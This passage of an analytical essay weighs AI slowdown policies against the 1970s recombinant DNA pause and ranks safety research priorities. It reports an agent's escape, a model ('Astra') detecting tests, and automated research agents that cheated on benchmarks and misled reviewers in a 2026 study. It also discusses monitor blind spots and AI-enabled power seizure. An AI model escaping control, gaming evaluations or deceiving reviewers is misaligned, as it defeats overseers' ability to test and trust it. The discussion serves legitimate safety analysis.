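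OpenAI's experience in the autumn lends this some support, because one agent's escape led the company to halt work on its most capable models. A planned six-week delay would, on average, save as much time as it took if it cut the chance of an incident that stopped work for 24 weeks by 25 percentage points. The stoppages of 2026 were much shorter than that, so they don't justify such a delay by themselves. But if the incident were a disaster that led governments to ban the technology for ten years, reducing its chance by little more than one percentage point would justify a six-week delay.

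An accelerationist could therefore support pacing without caring about extinction. But a ban would hurt every developer, including the careful ones, while a company that delays voluntarily takes on the disadvantage itself. Each company would prefer that the others be careful, so this is also an argument for common rules.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Scientists once agreed to stop a promising line of research and then restarted it under rules. By 1973 biologists could join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

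Scientists appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier work required better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them, and a few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these precautions into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

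Unlike the pauses in 2026, this one covered named experiments in every laboratory and began with a call for a meeting to decide what should follow. It also led to graded precautions like those Amodei and OpenAI now propose. As now, the people who did the work largely wrote the rules for it, and critics at the time complained that the public had little say.

The comparison with AI is weakest on funding and commercial pressure. In 1974 most recombinant DNA research took place in academic laboratories that relied on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its rules by threatening to withhold funds. Nobody was selling a product yet, but commercial pressure soon followed. In 1977 researchers in San Francisco who were racing to clone the insulin gene used a carrier for it that the NIH had not yet certified. AI companies were already racing each other commercially when they first considered slowing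 down, and no funder can cut off all of them.

Biologists could also test their main safeguard by checking whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory. Bacteria don't behave differently because someone is testing them, but Astra could often detect when it was in a test, so a pause in AI might end with good test results that nobody could trust.

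## Which research should come first under each stance?

During a slowdown, researchers could develop better tests or work on alignment, security or protection against engineered viruses, but there are too few of them to do everything at once. Supporters of caution, decisive control and speed rank these tasks differently, but they can all start by asking how much each result would help.

### What an answer is worth

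The value of information is how much better people can expect to do with an answer than without it. In the earlier example, a government had to decide whether to let a company build a system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Building at once was worth 45. If the government knew in advance whether the system was dangerous, it would allow it only if it was safe, which is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95 on average. Knowing is therefore worth 95 − 45 = 50, and no study of the question could be worth more.

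With p for the probability of danger, b for the benefit and L for the loss, the formula is

value of perfect information = (1 − p)b − max[(1 − p)b − pL, 0].

The last term is the value of building now or of never building, whichever is higher. The answer is worth 10 to someone who puts the risk at 1%, about 90 at 9%, 80 at 20% and only 1 at 99%. It is worth most to people who see building and banning as almost equally good choices. So anyone who justifies a policy by how little we know should also want to spend a lot on finding out the answer.

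Real studies give imperfect answers. The test in the earlier example caught half of all dangerous systems and wrongly flagged a fifth of the safe ones, which made it worth only 6. At a 5% risk, raising the catch rate by ten percentage points would raise its value by 5, while cutting the false alarm rate by ten points would raise it by 9.5.

Someone who puts the risk at 20% would favor a ban by default, and the same test would be worth nothing to them. A system that passed would still have about a 14% chance of being dangerous, and building is not worth the risk when that chance is above about 9%. A pass would change their mind only if the test caught more than 68% of dangerous systems. Each ten percentage points beyond that would add 20 to the test's value. Two people can therefore want different improvements to the same test just because they disagree about the risk.

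These calculations need a probability, and people under deep uncertainty can't agree on one. A funder can still ask which results of a study would change someone's decision, and reject the study if none would.

### Can it wait, and does it speed up the danger?

Some research would be useful but isn't worth doing now. Suppose a team needs five years to solve a problem, and in four years AI systems will be able to solve it in a month. The AI systems would finish first, so the team would have wasted its time. If the team needs only two years, people gain about two years' use of the answer. Those two years could matter a great deal if the problem is how to detect deception, because people would need the answer before trusting those AI systems with anything important.

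Other research makes AI safer but also helps developers build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose the risk is 20% and safety research as a whole removes a tenth of it each year. A project that lowered the risk by an extra percentage point but brought the dangerous system forward by six months would leave the risk roughly unchanged, because the lost research time would add about one point back.

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and other funders influence the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase a risk and bringing forward those that reduce it. This works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible.

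One of the co-authors, Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes three kinds of helpful technology:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, like the electronic locks that the United States began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies, such as seat belts and airbags, protect people without changing it.
- Substitutes give the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does for fossil fuels.

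For AI, the equivalents might be a training method that makes a model report when it has broken a rule, software that is harder to hack, and a narrow model for drug discovery instead of a general one.

The approach works best when the threat is specific and the remedy acts on it directly. Quantum computers may one day break nearly all current encryption, so Google, the American government and others are already developing replacements. But people can misjudge how a technology can be used. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. According to Sandberg, American engineers translated his book and used it in designing a stealth bomber.

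In AI, it can be hard to tell safety research from capability research even after the work is finished. *Safetywashing* (2024) points out that people can usually tell a more secure computer from a faster one, but that safety and general ability are closely linked in AI. A more capable model causes fewer accidents but can do more harm if misused. Training a model to behave as people prefer may make it safer, but also more capable, because people prefer intelligent assistants. A developer can therefore present ordinary progress as safety research. A fairer test would compare two models of equal general ability, only one of which had the safety training.

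### What people can leave to later AI

Some people conclude that only alignment needs work now, because an aligned superintelligence could solve humanity's other problems and a misaligned one may make them irrelevant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, accepts this reasoning for some problems. AI may soon be far better at finding new drugs than scientists searching by hand, and nanotechnology will probably come so late that only a few people need to study it yet.

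The paper argues that other problems can't wait. Some will arrive too early. For example, a small group might use AI well short of superintelligence to seize a country, and any more powerful system built later would then obey that group. Others take a long time to prepare for, because governments need years to negotiate treaties and officials need time to learn about the technology. Even simple obstacles matter, such as rules that stop civil servants in sensitive jobs from using the best models.

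Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China could promise now that whichever builds superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to offer the other a share. The winner would also have little reason to keep an earlier promise, which makes research on enforcing such agreements more urgent.

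*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends making AI able to help with these problems sooner, for example by collecting data and building suitable tools. This recommendation is harder to accept because, although tools for forecasting or checking facts seem fairly safe, a tool that is good at research in general would also help developers build the next model.

### What cautious people would fund

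A delay is worthwhile only if people learn something from it, so cautious people have most reason to fund work on understanding and testing models. If researchers could look inside a model and see that it was deceiving its testers, they might stop a launch that the model's behaviour alone would have justified.

MIRI's *Technical Governance* points out that behavioural tests can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not that it has no greater ability. Rare failures are also hard to rule out. After n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand clean tests leave a possible failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and it would take about three million to show that the rate is below one in a million. Even that many tests would be weak evidence if the model could tell it was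 being tested. Cautious people should therefore value ways to disguise tests or examine the model's internal workings more than a larger number of ordinary tests.

They also have reason to fund research on verifying agreements, because a country that pauses needs to know whether others have paused too. It would be hard to leave this research to later AI, since engineers would have to design, build and install inspection equipment before a treaty could rely on it. The research also does little to speed up dangerous capabilities.

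### Security, verification or a lead

Supporters of decisive control need security against model theft whether they want to ban superintelligence or build it first, because a stolen copy could break a ban or wipe out a lead. Unlike supporters of a ban, those who want to build it first will also fund capability research, which by design brings the danger closer. They may plan to use their lead for safety research, but a few months will achieve little unless that research goes very fast. They therefore also need a safety programme that is ready to start as soon as the leader pauses capability work.

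MIRI moved from alignment research to arguing for a ban. For most of its more than 20 years, it worked mainly on alignment and produced mathematical papers on subjects such as how to design a machine that accepts correction. MIRI (2024) announced that the field was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and alignment research is now a small part of its work. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* proposes building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere, and later using it for an internationally coordinated halt.

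If MIRI is right about the odds, its move into policy makes sense, because even a small contribution to a treaty could be worth more than a good paper that comes too late. But MIRI's own slow progress on mathematical theory is weak evidence about whether experiments on current models will succeed. Ending a halt would also require alignment research, and nobody would be doing any if every alignment researcher followed MIRI into policy.

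Research on what rivals intend can be valuable too, because in the earlier calculation the American case for racing depended mostly on whether China would stop. MIRI keeps a memo, updated in October 2026, of statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures as evidence that China is willing to engage on AI governance. The statements are worth collecting, but they are easy to make, and an offer to open a data centre to inspectors would be much better evidence.

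### What automated researchers can do

People who favour speed have most reason to fund applications, such as new medicines, because these bring benefits even if superintelligence comes late. They also want defences that let society use powerful models safely. Many hope that AI will do much of the alignment research, so that safety can keep up without a slowdown.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how far this already works. They chose ten known faults measurable with public benchmarks, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and giving in to prompts designed to get round safeguards. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open-weight model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents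 shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these figures with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers tested on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size, still worked.

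For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each had up to eight hours. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and did so on all seven faults. Starting them from a human idea did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people had no chance to test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The number of attempts could explain most of the difference. If human and AI ideas were equally good on average, and each was an independent draw, the best of 150 AI ideas would beat the best of four human ideas about 97% of the time, and would win on all seven faults about four times out of five. So the study is good evidence that agents can search cheaply, at about $4 an hour compared with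 the $150 the researchers earned, but poor evidence that they have better ideas.

In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours preparing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version then scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the released model scored 72%. Of the study's trials, this one came closest to an AI system aligning a more capable successor. But Opus was only slightly more capable than Sonnet, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

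The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a better score by chance. In eight cases they tried to mislead the reviewer. The cheating detector also relied on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed tricks that this model wouldn't recognize.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks are only a rough guide to how a model behaves in real use, and that they didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. Their agents also can't work on a fault that nobody has learned to measure, and would make slower progress on faults that appear only after days of work. This suggests people can increasingly leave well-measured faults to AI and spend their own time finding and measuring new ones. It doesn't support postponing all alignment research, especially since agents that can improve an honesty score can presumably improve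 a programming score too.

### Errors that nobody notices

Much of the research needed for superintelligence has no score, so somebody must judge, for example, whether an experiment on a weak model is evidence about a much stronger one. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that AI could get such judgements badly wrong even if it wasn't trying to sabotage the work.

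Part of the problem is training. If developers reward an AI system for research that human reviewers approve, it learns to avoid the errors that reviewers notice, but not the ones they miss. In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until experiments and then a better theory changed their minds. With superintelligence, that correction might come too late.

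People can also draw the wrong conclusion from sound studies if they treat them as independent when they aren't. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is dangerous, and ten studies each find evidence that is twice as likely if the system is safe. If the studies are independent, the chance of danger falls to about 0.02%. If they all rest on the same assumption and together provide no more evidence than one study, it falls only to about 11%. Copies of one AI model are especially likely to share assumptions, and they can write far more papers than people can check.

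*Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* argues that funders shouldn't try to make AI better at alignment research for now. More capable models will probably be better at it anyway, but nobody knows how to ensure that they are trustworthy. That is a good reason to work on checking AI's research instead. Bowkis and colleagues suggest hiding errors in a collection of papers to test whether reviewers can find them with AI's help. They also suggest having people judge work outside their field, where experts can mark the answers. Supporters of speed should want to fund these experiments, because their plan depends on the result.

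### Writing down what nobody understands

Two proposals from 2026 would build humility into safety research and into the decisions that rely on it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do on average, while safety researchers have to show what it won't do in the worst case. A 99.9% success rate is excellent in most of AI, but the failures in the other 0.1% may be what matters for safety.

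Navaie proposes a code of eight principles that would let outsiders check safety claims. The principles include independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, nine discussed their limitations, but none cited an independent replication or audit of its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and the sample was small enough that the true share with such checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, the results suggest that admitting uncertainty is already common in the field but checking each other's work is not. Funding replications would probably help more than writing longer limitations sections.

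*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the person who approves a system. A good safety report used to be a sign that its writers understood the system, but AI can now write a convincing report that nobody understands. The paper proposes that the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand the system and its surroundings, the case for its safety, the decision itself, and why they framed it as they did. They would support this claim by explaining, reasoning, predicting, challenging and revising. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters.

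That list is close to what philosophers mean by owning one's limitations. But Barrett and colleagues have tried the method only on a fictional robotics company and on Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that superintelligence would kill everyone. They designed tests for decision-makers, but nobody has taken them yet. A real trial would be cheap and would usefully show how many executives could pass. If nobody could pass the test for a very capable system, a cautious developer would have good reason not to launch it, but a competitor might drop the requirement.

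### Work that all three stances have reason to fund

Some projects are useful for different reasons to people who agree about little else:

| Work | Caution | Decisive control | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting models from theft | Nobody can pause a stolen model | A theft can end a lead or break a ban | A disaster with a stolen model could lead to harsh rules |
| Tests that models can't recognize | Show when a pause can safely end | Show which projects to stop | Let safe systems through sooner |
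| Independent checks on safety research | Catch false reassurance | Give rivals evidence they can both accept | Let AI do more of the research |
| Defences against cyberattacks and pandemics | Make mistakes easier to survive | Limit the harm from projects the controller misses | Let people use new models sooner |

None of this research can safely wait until superintelligence exists, and most of it does little to make AI more capable. Cyber defence needs the most care, because a tool that finds flaws in software is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Developers can reduce that danger by giving defenders the tool first. Research on verifying treaties isn't in the table because someone who opposes every limit on AI has little reason to fund it. They might change their mind if they expected a treaty anyway, since good inspections could allow narrower restrictions.

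The three camps don't have to agree on a joint budget. Sandberg notes that the unilateralist's curse becomes an advantage when a project is good, because only one funder needs to see its value. If each of five funders independently has an even chance of recognizing a good project, there is a 97% chance that at least one will pay for it. But one mistaken funder could also pay for a harmful project, so funding projects separately is best suited to work that would waste only money if it failed.
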